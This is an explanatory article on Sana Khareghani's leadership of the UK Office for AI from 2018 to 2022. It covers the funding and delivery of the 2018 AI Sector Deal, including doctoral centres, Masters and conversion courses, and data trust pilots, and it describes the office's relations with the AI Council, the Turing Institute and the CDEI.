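# Sana Khareghani at the UK Office for AI and the delivery of the 2018 AI Sector Deal

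## What was the Office for AI, and what was Khareghani appointed to do?

Sana Khareghani is a computer scientist and former civil servant who was the first head of the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI), from May 2018 to April 2022. The office was a small unit shared by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Its original task was to carry out the AI Sector Deal, an April 2018 agreement in which the government, companies and universities promised money and measures to expand the UK's AI industry.

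Khareghani came to government from technology and consulting. CogX's *Sana Khareghani*, a speaker's biography from her time in the post, lists a BSc in computer science, an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work as a software engineer in large companies and start-ups, and later work as a management consultant advising senior officials in North America, Europe and the Middle East. Champions Speakers Agency's *Sana Khareghani* places her at the company MDA as a software engineer in 2001, at the consultancy Booz & Company in 2007, and at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK government, as senior adviser for strategic change in 2013. The order of events agrees with CogX's, though a speakers' agency is not an ideal source for a career history. If the last date is right, Khareghani first entered government about five years before taking over the Office for AI.

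### From the Hall–Pesenti review to the AI Sector Deal

The Deal grew out of an independent review that the government announced in its Digital Strategy of March 2017. The government gave the work to Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech. They presented "Growing the AI industry in the UK", usually called the Hall–Pesenti review, on 15 October 2017 (UK government, 2017). Research Live's *Government review outlines plan for UK to become AI ‘world leader’* reported that the review made 18 recommendations and predicted that AI could be worth £630 billion to the UK economy by 2035.

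Some of the recommendations concerned research. In the text on the UK government website, Hall and Pesenti proposed making the Alan Turing Institute, which then had five member universities, the national institute for AI as well as data science. They also wanted universities to use clear and, where possible, common rules for licensing inventions and forming spin-out companies, and they wanted research funders to coordinate demand for computing power.

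On 27 November 2017, six weeks after the review, the government published its Industrial Strategy, a general plan for raising productivity. It named four "Grand Challenges", fields in which ministers wanted the UK to lead the world: AI and data, mobility, clean growth and the ageing society. The strategy also introduced sector deals, partnerships between the government and a single industry intended to make that industry more productive. The first four covered life sciences, construction, AI and car-making.

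A sector deal was a set of promises by government and industry. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* lists each side's actions separately under the five "foundations" of the Industrial Strategy (ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places). Greg Clark, the business secretary, and Matt Hancock, the digital secretary, signed the foreword along with Hall and Pesenti, whose review the Deal responded to. Hancock launched the Deal at Imperial College London on 26 April 2018.

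### What the money consisted of

The government valued the package at up to £0.95 billion, made up of up to £603 million in newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets. About 64% of the total was therefore new. The total excluded another £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles, which would have brought it to almost £1.2 billion.

The £603 million of "newly allocated" funding probably included both private and government money. More than 50 companies and organisations contributed to the Deal, according to the UK government's launch-day press release, *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018). It lists almost £300 million of new private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated government money for AI research, which add up to roughly £600 million. If these two amounts make up the £603 million, new public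 money was only about a third of the headline figure.

The private part also included companies' own planned investments. Global Brain, a Japanese venture capital firm, was to put £35 million into UK start-ups, and Chrysalix, a Vancouver venture capital firm, planned to invest up to £110 million in AI and robotics from a new European headquarters in the UK. If the government counted both sums in full, they made up nearly half of the private total.

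Much of the public money went through existing bodies. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, had £300 million for data science and AI. Other money came from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, a research fund open to many industries, whose programmes needed the Treasury to approve a business case. The Office for AI was there to make sure all these parties did what they had promised, not to control the money.

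### Who answered to whom

The Deal's implementation plan described how this was supposed to work. The office would first agree a plan for each section of the Deal, including measures of success. It would then review progress against the objectives and report regularly to the AI Council, a new advisory group of leading figures from industry and academia, with ministers also represented. Ministers would question the office about progress in "challenge sessions". The Industrial Strategy team, which dealt with all the sector deals, would test the timetable, the metrics and the level of ambition, and would take problems to ministers.

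On paper, the office had to both support the AI Council and report to it, so the council relied for support on the officials whose work it was meant to oversee. The plan gives the office the lead in "oversight of the implementation" and, a few lines later, has the council "oversee and drive" the same implementation. The ministers and the Industrial Strategy team were in a clearer position, since neither relied on the office in this way.

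The government intended to set up the office, the AI Council and an interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), its new advisory body on the ethical use of data and AI, in the second quarter of 2018. The first annual review of the Deal was planned for the first quarter of 2019, so a head who arrived in May had at most eleven months to agree the plans and measures and show some progress against them.

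### The appointment, the rank and the team

The two departments were already looking for that head three months before they published the Deal. In the week after Theresa May, then prime minister, spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2018, Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported that DCMS and BEIS were setting up a joint Office for AI and recruiting a "deputy director, head of office for AI" at a salary of £65,000 to £80,000. Computer Weekly linked the job to the 2017 Budget and the Industrial Strategy, as the Deal was not yet out.

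The government announced Khareghani's appointment in May 2018. Research Professional News described her as a civil servant and computer scientist. It reported, in nearly the same words as the implementation plan, that her first duties were to lead the work on a plan for each section of the Deal and to decide how to measure progress on each.

Deputy director is the lowest grade of the UK's senior civil service, one step below director. The grade came with the post, since a later head, Sam Cannicott, was also a deputy director, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. Khareghani therefore had directors above her, including Rannia Leontaridi, director of business growth at BEIS. CogX's *Dr. Rannia Leontaridi OBE, FRSA* calls Leontaridi "Co-Director" of the office and also, confusingly, its head. "Co-Director" suggests a counterpart at DCMS, though CogX names none. The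 arrangement seems to have continued in some form after both women left, because the AI Council's minutes for 27 September 2022 list Gemma Peck of BEIS as director of "Business Growth and OAI" (Office for AI).

The best evidence for the size of the team is *Algorithm*, a magazine the Office for AI produced in 2021, which lists 18 people as the office, with Khareghani first. The list is incomplete for the year as a whole, since the AI Council's minutes for 9 September 2021 include Dylan Evans, an Office for AI official who is not on it. The team may also have been quite different in 2018, when the office started. Still, a unit of about this size could not have run the Deal's programmes itself, and had to work through research councils, other departments and companies.

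The office's remit changed during those years while Khareghani's title stayed the same. By the time the UK government published *AI Sector Deal one year on*, the office was responsible for the whole AI and Data Grand Challenge as well as the commitments in the Deal. *Algorithm* describes it as the unit that oversees the National AI Strategy, the ten-year plan of September 2021.

### The end of the post

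Khareghani was still speaking for the office in March 2022. AIhub's *AI UK* (2022) reports that she explained the next phase of the National AI Strategy at the Alan Turing Institute's conference on 22 and 23 March. According to DCMS's record of officials who move to outside jobs, she left the civil service on 29 April and became chief strategy officer of the company EscherCloud on 9 May. She had led the office for just under four years.

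DCMS approved the move with conditions. During the notice period it kept Khareghani away from decisions and data on the government's forthcoming white paper on AI regulation, to avoid any impression that her new employer had an advantage over competitors. This restriction may explain why the AI Council's minutes for 28 April 2022, the day before she left, do not list her among the officials, since the white paper was on the agenda. For six months from 1 May she was to have no involvement with the government on AI, and for a year she had to tell a DCMS director about any work close to her former responsibilities.

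The office later became part of the AI Policy Directorate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence*. The government has withdrawn the Deal as a current policy paper and refers readers to the Modern Industrial Strategy of June 2025.

### Who can take credit for the £1 billion?

Some later biographies give Khareghani a larger role in the funding than the dates support. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana Khareghani* credits her with leading the team to publish the National AI Strategy and "invest £1billion in the UK AI ecosystem". Speakout, a speakers' agency, says she directed "a transformative £1 billion investment". Neither names the AI Sector Deal, but ministers used that figure for it. On the day of publication, the digital minister Margot James put the package at "almost £1billion" in *Margot James'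 statement on AI Sector Deal*, while Hancock rounded it up to "a billion pounds" in *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*.

However, Hancock said this in April, and the government announced Khareghani's appointment in May, when the commitments and the sums attached to them were already in print. None of these biographies mentions her working on the Deal before then, and the one earlier government job that Champions Speakers Agency lists was at the Cabinet Office, outside the two departments whose secretaries of state signed the foreword. She may still have contributed to the Deal, since officials often advise colleagues elsewhere and the search for a head of office had been going on since January, but there is no positive evidence that she did.

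The claim also seems to be a late addition. The biography that CompTIA, an IT trade association, used for an event in October 2023 matches Responsible AI UK's almost word for word, but credits Khareghani only with the National AI Strategy. CompTIA's version gives the grant behind Responsible AI UK as £31 million and Responsible AI UK's gives it as £35 million, so Responsible AI UK's version, which includes the claim, is probably more recent.

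The phrase "leading the team to invest" contains some truth if it means overseeing the Deal's delivery. The headline totals were only "up to" figures, and the promises still had to be turned into university places, research programmes and working institutions. Khareghani led the team responsible for that work for nearly four years. Even so, "invest" is a poor word for overseeing a package in which private firms and research councils held so much of the money, and "directed" is worse. The evidence supports saying that she led the office responsible for delivering a deal worth up to £0.95 billion, whose terms ministers had published before they announced her appointment.

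## What did the Sector Deal deliver?

By May 2021 the government had started the main programmes it promised in the AI Sector Deal, but it is harder to establish how well they worked. The best figures are for education, where one programme enrolled three times as many students as planned and another provided only about a fifth of its planned places.

The UK government published a one-year report on the Deal in May 2019 and a fuller version that July. Its *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) updated the list of results. The table compares the main promises of April 2018 with the results in the 2021 list.

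| Promise in 2018 | Result in the 2021 list | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 200 extra doctoral students a year | 16 training centres, up to £100 million, 1,000 PhDs over five years | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), universities |
| Turing Fellowships, starting with 10 people | £46 million for fellowships | Alan Turing Institute, UKRI |
| Industry-funded Masters courses, 200 students a year | 18 sponsors, no student numbers | Institute of Coding, for the Office for AI |
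| A study of the need for conversion courses | Up to 2,500 places and 1,000 scholarships | Office for Students, universities |
| Explore data trusts | Three pilots | Open Data Institute, Office for AI, Innovate UK |
| More use of AI in the public sector | A review, a guide and procurement guidelines | Government Digital Service, Office for AI |
| Research on AI for early diagnosis | Five pathology and imaging centres, up to £100 million | Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund |
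| Support for AI firms outside London | A growth programme for 29 firms, then 32 | Tech Nation |

### Doctoral places and fellowships

In the Deal, the UK government promised to build towards 200 extra doctoral students a year in AI and related subjects by 2020–21, and to support at least 1,000 doctoral places "at any one time" by 2025. In February 2019 it announced 16 Centres for Doctoral Training, university programmes in which a group of PhD students starts together each year. The centres were to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, or 200 a year, which matches the first promise.

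The second promise needed slightly more. According to the University of Bristol's *About the Centre*, the centre recruited students from 2019 to 2023 and its last group will graduate in July 2027, so a doctorate there takes about four years. If the other centres are similar, 200 new students a year would fill about 800 places at once. The government would then need another 200 students with other public funding. This is quite possible because research councils also support doctoral students in other ways.

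Companies contributed more than the Deal's estimate of about £60 million. Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) gives £78 million from industry, £23 million from universities and £100 million from the government. Ministers had already promised that £100 million in the Deal, so it was not additional funding.

The first 200 students were due to start at 14 universities. A final completion rate won't be available until at least 2027, when Bristol's last students finish. The programme outlasted the Deal. In *How we work in artificial intelligence*, UKRI, the public body that brings together the UK's research councils, describes a further £117 million for a second round of centres, with the first students starting in 2024–25.

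There is less evidence about the Turing AI Fellowships, which were meant to attract leading researchers to the UK and keep them there. The Deal included plans for a first group of 10 fellows. The 2021 list gives the cost, £46 million, but not the number of fellows. That would be a lot of money for 10 people, so the scheme probably grew.

### Two kinds of Masters course

The industry-funded Masters programme fell far short of the Deal's plan, which was for companies to pay for a degree with a built-in internship, starting with 200 students a year. The 2021 list names 18 companies that funded places or placements, among them DeepMind, BAE Systems and Welsh Water, but gives no number of students. Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme*, counted 125 scholarships and placements from 19 companies over three years, compared with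 the 600 there would have been at 200 a year.

Even 125 probably overstates the effect. The figure combines scholarships with work placements, and the evaluators warned that companies might have funded some of the scholarships anyway.

Part of the trouble was how the departments set up the programme. DCMS gave the Institute of Coding, a network of universities and employers, £394,000 over three years to introduce willing companies to universities. The government's business case aimed for 200 places, but the Institute's grant agreement did not include that target and did not cover sales or marketing. The Office for AI remained responsible for the targets but depended on the Institute to meet them.

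The Institute contacted 442 companies, and about 4% took part. The main deterrent was the risk that a sponsored student would go to work for someone else. Covid-19 also made employers cautious. Some companies preferred apprenticeships, which lead directly to a job and are already funded by large employers through a levy. The Institute also complained that year-to-year funding disrupted its staffing.

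The programme raised about £1.3 million from industry, compared with about £5 million expected in the business case. Campbell-Jack and colleagues could not verify the £1.3 million because the money did not pass through the Institute. They divided it by the government's £394,000 to get a "Benefit Cost Ratio" of 3.3. That name is misleading because a company's spending on a scholarship is also a cost, and the benefit depends on what the student learns and does afterwards. The evaluation did not cover student outcomes, partly because nobody had required the Institute to collect data on students.

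The government went further than the Deal had promised on conversion courses, which are Masters courses for graduates of other subjects. The Deal said only that industry would help "assess the potential role" for them. In June 2019 the prime minister announced 2,500 places, with up to 1,000 scholarships. The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, ran the programme with £13.5 million of public money.

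Mellors-Bourne (2024), who evaluated the courses for the regulator, found that more than 7,600 students had enrolled on 37 courses at 28 institutions over three academic years. Universities had awarded more than 950 of the £10,000 scholarships to women, Black students, disabled students and other underrepresented groups. At least 85% of students in the earlier intakes had finished or were expected to finish, and Mellors-Bourne predicted at least 6,000 graduates in all.

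However, the courses increasingly trained people from abroad. Students from the UK made up 56% of the intake in 2020–21 but only 14% in 2022–23. The target was to add 2,500 skilled people to the UK workforce, so graduates who leave the country do not count towards it. With 6,000 graduates, about two in five would have to take up AI or data work in the UK to meet it.

That seems achievable, but the evidence is limited. It comes from a survey of 265 graduates two months after their courses ended, when 45% had already found a new job. Among those with a new job or an offer, 88% said the work was directly related to their course, and many international students had found such work in the UK. Graduates who had found good jobs may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

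Enrolment continued to rise after the first programme ended. The Office for Students' *Taking the UK’s digital workforce to the next level* reports a further 9,800 enrolments between the 2023–24 academic year and March 2025, bringing the total to about 17,400.

### The data trust pilots

Organisations often hold data that others could use to train AI systems, but are reluctant to share it, perhaps because they worry about privacy, commercial secrets or losing control of how others use it. In a data trust, an independent party decides who may use the data and for what purpose. The Hall–Pesenti review recommended data trusts, and the government promised in the Deal to "explore" them with industry. This was a fairly modest commitment, as it did not require anyone to set one up.

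The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works to widen access to data, ran three data trust pilots between December 2018 and March 2019. According to the Open Data Institute (2019), the Office for AI paid for two, on the illegal wildlife trade and on food waste. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, paid for the third, on services in the London borough of Greenwich. The aim of this stage was to produce a "blueprint" and some recommendations, although the title of the ODI's *UK’s first data trusts to tackle illegal wildlife trade and food waste* suggests that the trusts already existed.

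For the wildlife pilot, the Open Data Institute (ODI) worked with WILDLABS Tech Hub, a conservation technology programme. The ODI describes two possible uses for a trust. Conservation groups could pool images to train software that helps border officers recognise illegal animal products. They could also pool sound recordings and camera-trap pictures to train software that sends real-time alerts, for example when it detects a gunshot. *WILDLABS TECH HUB* (De Silva and Maxwell, 2020) reports that the research consisted of interviews with 18 people from conservation groups, technology companies, law enforcement and government. The interviewers also spoke to the Office for AI, which was paying for the work.

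The UK government was probably wrong when it wrote in July 2019 that "we trained algorithms" with the shared images and sounds. The ODI, De Silva and Maxwell all treated both uses as questions to investigate. Maxwell led the Tech Hub programme and would have known if the pilot had produced working software. The government may have confused the pilot with the Tech Hub's separate support scheme for start-ups, which helped developers of devices that detect gunshots and poachers.

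The food waste pilot was also a study, in which the Open Data Institute worked with WRAP, which campaigns against waste, to examine how UK businesses track food waste along the supply chain and what stops them from sharing the figures. The institute then designed legal and governance structures that other countries could copy.

The Greenwich pilot had the most specific material to work with. The Open Data Institute looked at data on parking spaces for coaches, electric vehicles and car clubs, and data from sensors on a council housing block's heating system. It held workshops and drafted an outline of a trust, and solicitors wrote a report on the legal questions. *Report on Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot*, by the public participation charity Involve, describes a small workshop with members of the public and a "generic design" for how a trust might make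 decisions.

The UK government acknowledged in its one-year report that the research covered only the first stages of a trust, "scoping and co-design". The pilots could therefore show whether people found the idea attractive and what a trust might look like, but not whether one would work, since that would require real trustees to decide who got real data.

The ODI presented its findings on 15 April 2019 at the Royal Society of Arts in London, with Khareghani in the audience. It reported "huge demand" from organisations wanting to explore data trusts. It also thought trusts could help where the parties had conflicting interests, as when academics collect wildlife data for research and developers want the same data for a product. But the ODI found no single model to suit every case. Its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, asked for money to further develop pilots such as the wildlife one, and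 for more research on how to audit and regulate trusts.

London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute’s work on data trusts* (2019) came out at about the same time, but the ODI had commissioned it. The assessment concentrates on the economic case for data trusts, such as whether they could help organisations share data when the market fails to make this happen.

About a year later the claim of huge demand looked weaker. Hardinges (2020), in *Data trusts in 2020*, wrote for the ODI that much of the demand had been "top down", coming more from people with large policy aims, such as reducing the power of technology companies, than from organisations that held data and wanted someone else to look after it. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because an organisation can be keen to explore the idea of a trust without being ready to give up control of its data,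 as a working trust requires.

The lawyers on the pilots advised that trust law was unsuitable, mainly because data cannot be the property of a trust under existing law. Ben McFarlane, a law professor, questioned this, and Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence similarly argued that a trust could hold people's rights over their data, such as those under data protection law, even if it could not hold the data itself. The ODI decided it could continue without settling the matter. It changed its definition of a data trust to require a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, and argued that other legal forms could impose this duty too.

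When people asked Hardinges for examples of existing data trusts, he suggested bodies such as UK Biobank, which has looked after genetic data and samples from about half a million people since 2006. He described the ODI's pilots as "first attempts to experiment". In 2020 the partners in the wildlife pilot were still looking for money to set up a trust, according to De Silva and Maxwell. In its 2021 list, the government mentioned the same three pilots and no later work. The Office for AI had kept its promise to explore data trusts, but the pilots had not led to the data sharing that the Deal was meant to produce.

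### Advice for the public sector

The Deal included a £20 million GovTech Fund to pay technology companies to solve problems in public services. The fund is not on the 2021 list, and the Office for AI's own work in this area was mostly advice.

The office began by commissioning a review of where AI could make public services better or more productive. The Government Digital Service, which helps departments with technology, led the review with the consultancy Faculty. After the review, the Government Digital Service and the Office for AI published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* in 2019.

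Public bodies buy much of their technology from companies, so the office also worked on procurement. The government published the office's *Guidelines for AI procurement* on 8 June 2020, as Local Government Lawyer reported. *Guidelines for AI procurement* lists the World Economic Forum and three government purchasing and technology bodies as partners. It describes the guidelines, which are principles rather than binding rules, as the first of their kind and "not exhaustive".

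The guidelines were meant for more people than procurement officers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), the international version, also addresses policy officials, data scientists and the companies selling the technology. The wider audience makes sense because a procurement officer can only judge a bid properly if someone has defined the problem and knows what data is available. The government hoped the guidelines would help buyers evaluate suppliers and buy AI responsibly.

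The office tested a draft of the guidelines at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, in 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Pilot* names two UK teams that tried them, at the Food Standards Agency and BEIS. BEIS was one of the office's parent departments, so its trial was a less demanding test of whether outsiders could use the guidelines.

The Food Standards Agency built a proof of concept for an AI tool to help councils decide which food businesses to inspect first, but it seems to have decided against putting the tool into use. It is not clear whether this was the project on which the agency piloted the guidelines. If it was, the decision could mean that the guidelines were little help or that the agency was more careful because of them.

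The guidelines were also used abroad. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) describes later pilots in Brazil with the São Paulo metro and the Hospital das Clínicas. The Forum calls the work abroad successful, but it had helped write the guidelines.

### Hospitals, regions and other countries

The government put £50 million into five centres that use AI to analyse tissue samples and medical scans, in Coventry, Glasgow, Leeds, London and Oxford. It later promised up to £50 million more to expand them. Tech Nation, a publicly funded body that supported start-ups, ran a growth programme for 29 AI firms and then a second one for 32. Two thirds of the second group were based outside London, which fits the Deal's aim of spreading the industry around the country.

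Some other entries have a weaker connection with the Deal. The largest programme in the 2021 list is the Hartree National Centre for Digital Innovation in north-west England, which the Deal did not promise. The government contributed £172 million and IBM £38 million. The list also includes a £50 million package for Derry and Strabane in Northern Ireland, only part of which was for a digital research facility.

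The same is true of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that promotes responsible AI. The UK was a founding member and sent experts to its four working groups, but the Deal's international promises were mainly about exports, trade missions and attracting foreign companies. A government can reasonably report such things, but including them makes the list a poor guide to how much of the Deal the government delivered.

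### Metrics and evaluations

Both progress reports mostly list launches, publications and sums of money. The 2021 report introduces its whole section on skills with "we announced", although the first conversion students had enrolled by then and the industry-funded Masters programme was in its second year. Including student numbers would have made it much easier to see that one programme had succeeded and the other had failed.

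Neither progress report sets out the measures of success that the office was supposed to agree, or compares results with them. At least one programme, the industry-funded Masters, did have measurable aims. Its business case specified 200 places and about £5 million from companies, and Campbell-Jack and colleagues were able to judge the programme because they had those figures.

Both they and Mellors-Bourne were independent evaluators and unusually frank about what they could not measure, but each evaluation covers a single education programme. Together the two programmes cost the government about £14 million, equivalent to roughly 1.5% of the Deal's headline value, so their results cannot show what the Deal as a whole delivered.

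It is also hard to say how much of the rest was due to the office. UKRI funded the doctoral centres, and the money for the hospital centres and many of the company projects came through research funds and the health system. These bodies would have supported some AI research without the Deal. The office's influence is easiest to see in the smaller projects it paid for or helped write, such as the data trust pilots and the procurement guidelines.

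The government marked the July 2019 report as withdrawn on 23 June 2025. The Deal's current equivalent is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. In a 2026 progress report, the government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. A fixed list of 50 is easier to check than the Sector Deal reports, which added new projects over time. But the government is still assessing its own work, and an action can be complete without having had much effect.

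## How did the office work with the AI Council, the Turing Institute and the CDEI?

On paper, the Office for AI carried out government policy, the AI Council advised on it, the CDEI advised on ethics, and the Alan Turing Institute did research and wrote guidance. The office worked most closely with the council, because its staff ran the council's secretariat. The office's part in the work of the CDEI and the Turing Institute was smaller and is harder to trace.

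In June 2018, a month after announcing Khareghani's appointment, the UK government named Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI company CognitionX, as chair of the AI Council and Wendy Hall as "Skills Champion" for AI (*World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*). Roger Taylor was already chair of the CDEI. A 2019 Westminster eForum conference programme lists Sir Adrian Smith as director and chief executive of the Turing Institute.

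The same announcement named Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, as an adviser to the office, to give "expert industry guidance" on building the country's AI skills and capability. The government did not mention his hours, pay or length of service, or how it would deal with DeepMind's own interest in AI policy. Hassabis is not on the attendance list of any AI Council meeting from September 2019 to September 2021, though an adviser to the office did not need to attend. DeepMind had a separate seat on the council. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, sent apologies to the first three meetings, and Lila Ibrahim joined in March 2021.

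Publicity may have been one reason for the appointment. In his prepared remarks for the day, Hancock boasted that Britain had "the world's best AI company", presumably meaning DeepMind.

### A late start for the AI Council

The government had planned to set up the AI Council in the second quarter of 2018, but it named the members only in May 2019, after what it called wide engagement with industry, universities and the public sector. The council first met on 9 September 2019, more than 14 months late.

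By then the government had published both versions of its report on the Deal's first year. The office therefore had no council to report to while it was agreeing plans and measures for the Deal, when outside scrutiny would have been most useful.

The second meeting, in December 2019, fell just before a general election. The AI Council's minutes describe it as informal, with officials there only to listen and take notes. The council held its second formal meeting on 9 March 2020, almost two years after the Deal.

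The members came from companies such as Ocado, Mastercard and Microsoft, from universities and from public bodies. Smith and Dame Patricia Hodgson of the CDEI were both members, which should have helped the bodies coordinate. Smith's membership may not have helped much, because he missed the first meeting and then five in a row from March 2020 to March 2021. Some members also had business with the office. For example, Marc Warner's company, Faculty, had worked on the office's review of AI in public services.

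The government originally wanted the council to "oversee and drive" the Deal, but UK Government's *AI Council* does not list this among the council's aims, which are to exchange ideas, advise the office and the rest of government, look ahead to new technologies and work on public perception. The minutes of the council's first meeting are similar. Officials presented the office's history, and members chose data, skills and "narrative and perception" as their themes, with health as a common aim because the government was interested in it.

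The minutes up to September 2021 do not record the council comparing the Deal's results with its targets. They are short and may leave things out, but they include the office's updates, such as figures on who was receiving scholarships for conversion courses. In September 2021 members noted "the completion of commitments" in the Deal. The industry-funded Masters programme was far below its target at the time, so they can only have meant that the promised programmes existed.

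### What the office and the members wanted from each other

Khareghani is listed among the officials for eight of the nine AI Council meetings from September 2019 to September 2021. The minutes of the last meeting, on 9 September 2021, illustrate her role. She told members about new government appointments and a forthcoming consultation on data law. She also asked them to tell their networks about the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers examine investments for security risks, and the office supplied a toolkit of messages and graphics to help them do so. Her deputy for strategy then presented the draft National AI Strategy, and Khareghani and Goldstaub reviewed the council's first two years.

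The office thus used the council to reach industry as well as to get advice. There was nothing improper in this, but the council's role was very different from holding officials to account.

At the first meeting, AI Council members wanted start-ups and universities to have easier access to government data, and they suggested reviewing visa rules to attract people from abroad. In March 2020, after officials introduced a discussion paper on the future of AI in the UK, members asked for a strong government vision for AI, with suitable funding and departments working towards the same goals, according to the council's minutes.

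### From the AI Roadmap to the National AI Strategy

Three months later, on 11 June 2020, BEIS officials presented plans for a general research strategy to the AI Council, and members asked how it would fit with the government's other priorities. They returned to the problem while discussing a proposed research agency and the recovery from Covid-19. According to the minutes, the members agreed to write the vision themselves, along with a "Roadmap" of what it would require.

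The minutes suggest that the Roadmap did not originate with the office, although AIhub later credited the office with "initiating" it. The office's own staff provided the secretariat, so they had little reason to play down its part. The office did help in other ways. Officials at the June meeting said the government cared about jobs, growth and "levelling up" poorer regions, and the Roadmap's introduction appeals to the same priorities. Perhaps the officials influenced how members argued their case, though anyone seeking public money in 2020 would probably have made a similar one.

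Khareghani was absent for part of the final stage. In October Lorna Gratton, a DCMS director, stood in for her before a parliamentary committee, and in December Tim Cook attended the council as acting head of the office. The transcript of the October hearing, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), also helps to explain who was above Khareghani. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords' inquiry into AI, addressed Gratton as "co-head" of the office. Gratton, who had taken over from Gila Sacks that May, was probably the DCMS counterpart of Leontaridi, the "Co-Director" at BEIS, or of Leontaridi's successor.

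The AI Council published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021, after more than 50 meetings with people in the field. It made 16 recommendations, covering research, skills, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI across the economy. The council mainly asked for a National AI Strategy to set priorities and a timetable, since the government could not do everything at once. Members compared the UK with Germany, which had committed €3.1 billion to AI up to 2025, and France, which had pledged €1.5 billion up to 2022.

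Much of the Roadmap argued for continuing the Sector Deal on a larger scale. Members wanted the government to "double down" on the best of its existing investments and to run a ten-year programme of fellowships, PhDs, industry-led Masters courses and advanced apprenticeships. It is surprising that they included the Masters courses, since few companies had been willing to pay for them.

In February 2021 the government was still considering the idea of an AI strategy. On 11 March Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, confirmed at an AI Council meeting that the government would publish one that year. According to the council's minutes, the office presented the scope of the strategy at the same meeting. The office's economic adviser also asked members how to measure the UK's strength in AI.

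Members then led round-table discussions to gather evidence for the office. They also surveyed people working in AI and received over 400 responses. The Turing Institute agreed to host and analyse the survey, according to the AI Council's minutes for May. The office and its deputy head for strategy drew on the survey and the Roadmap, and the government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021, eight months after the Roadmap.

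The strategy has three pillars. Elliott (2022), in *Delivering the AI Strategy*, a record of a discussion at the Royal Society, gives them as follows:

- "Investing in the long-term needs of the AI ecosystem", which includes skills, data, computing power and finance.
- "Ensuring AI benefits all regions and sectors", which is about spreading the use of AI across the economy.
- "Governing AI effectively", which is about rules that encourage innovation and protect the public.

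Hall told the same meeting that the Roadmap "formed the basis" of the strategy. She was not neutral, since she sat on the council that wrote the Roadmap, but the dates and subjects support her claim. Parts of the Sector Deal also survived. The conversion courses continued, the government planned to double the number of Turing AI Fellowships, and Hall named data trusts as a key element. Like the Deal, the strategy aimed to spread AI beyond London. The largest change was that the strategy gave more weight to governance, which the Deal had given far less weight than growth.

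The council came closest to acting as an overseer after the strategy was published. The office had promised "detailed, measurable plans" for the first stage. When members discussed the resulting AI Action Plan in April 2022, they suggested publishing the reasons for choosing each indicator and giving more detail on the progress of each action, according to the AI Council's minutes. Similar suggestions about the Sector Deal in 2018 could have made its results much easier to judge.

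### Guidance and standards from the Turing Institute

The Turing Institute wrote two main pieces of guidance in these years. The first, in 2019, covered AI ethics and safety in the public sector, and accompanied the guide that the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service published that year. The second, in 2020, covered how organisations should explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected. The institute wrote it with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

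Gratton told the Lords that "we" had published advice with the Turing Institute on the ethical use of AI across the economy, but she did not name the document or say who had done what. The institute had the researchers, so the office probably did more to commission and promote the advice than to write it.

The AI Standards Hub originated in the National AI Strategy. Standards are agreed technical specifications, such as those for paper sizes or wireless communication. They are usually voluntary, but regulators can refer to them, and a country that helps write them can influence products sold worldwide. In January 2022 DCMS announced that the Turing Institute would pilot the hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, according to DWF's *Artificial Intelligence update January 2022* (2022).

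Khareghani's office had put the hub into the strategy, but the institute and its partners had to build it. It was to have an online database of AI standards, training, research on gaps in the existing standards, and ways for interested people to meet. When the institute held its conference that March, the hub had not yet done anything in public. The AI Council's minutes for September 2022 give its launch date as October, five months after Khareghani left.

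While the Turing Institute was advising on policy, the AI Council gave advice on how the institute should develop. In September 2020, with Smith absent, council members broadly agreed that it should grow into a nationwide body supporting regional networks, according to the council's minutes. The council's Roadmap went further and argued that the institute's original membership model had unintentionally excluded excellent research teams. It proposed a network of regional centres with the institute as headquarters, supported by long-term public funding.

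### The CDEI's reviews and its assurance roadmap

In late 2020 the CDEI finished its best-known early work, a review of bias in algorithmic decision-making. The review examined the use of algorithms in significant decisions about individuals and made recommendations to the government, regulators and industry. In June 2020 the CDEI had published the "AI Barometer", a study of opportunities and risks in five sectors, including criminal justice, health and financial services. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, told the Lords that the study had found concern about companies' lack of openness, for example about the tools they use to make decisions.

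Neither seems to have been a joint project with the office. The AI Council's minutes for December 2020 list the bias review in the office's update to members, along with news from the Turing Institute. At its first meeting, the council said it should look to work with the CDEI on promoting AI ethics to the public, but the later minutes do not describe a joint project of that kind.

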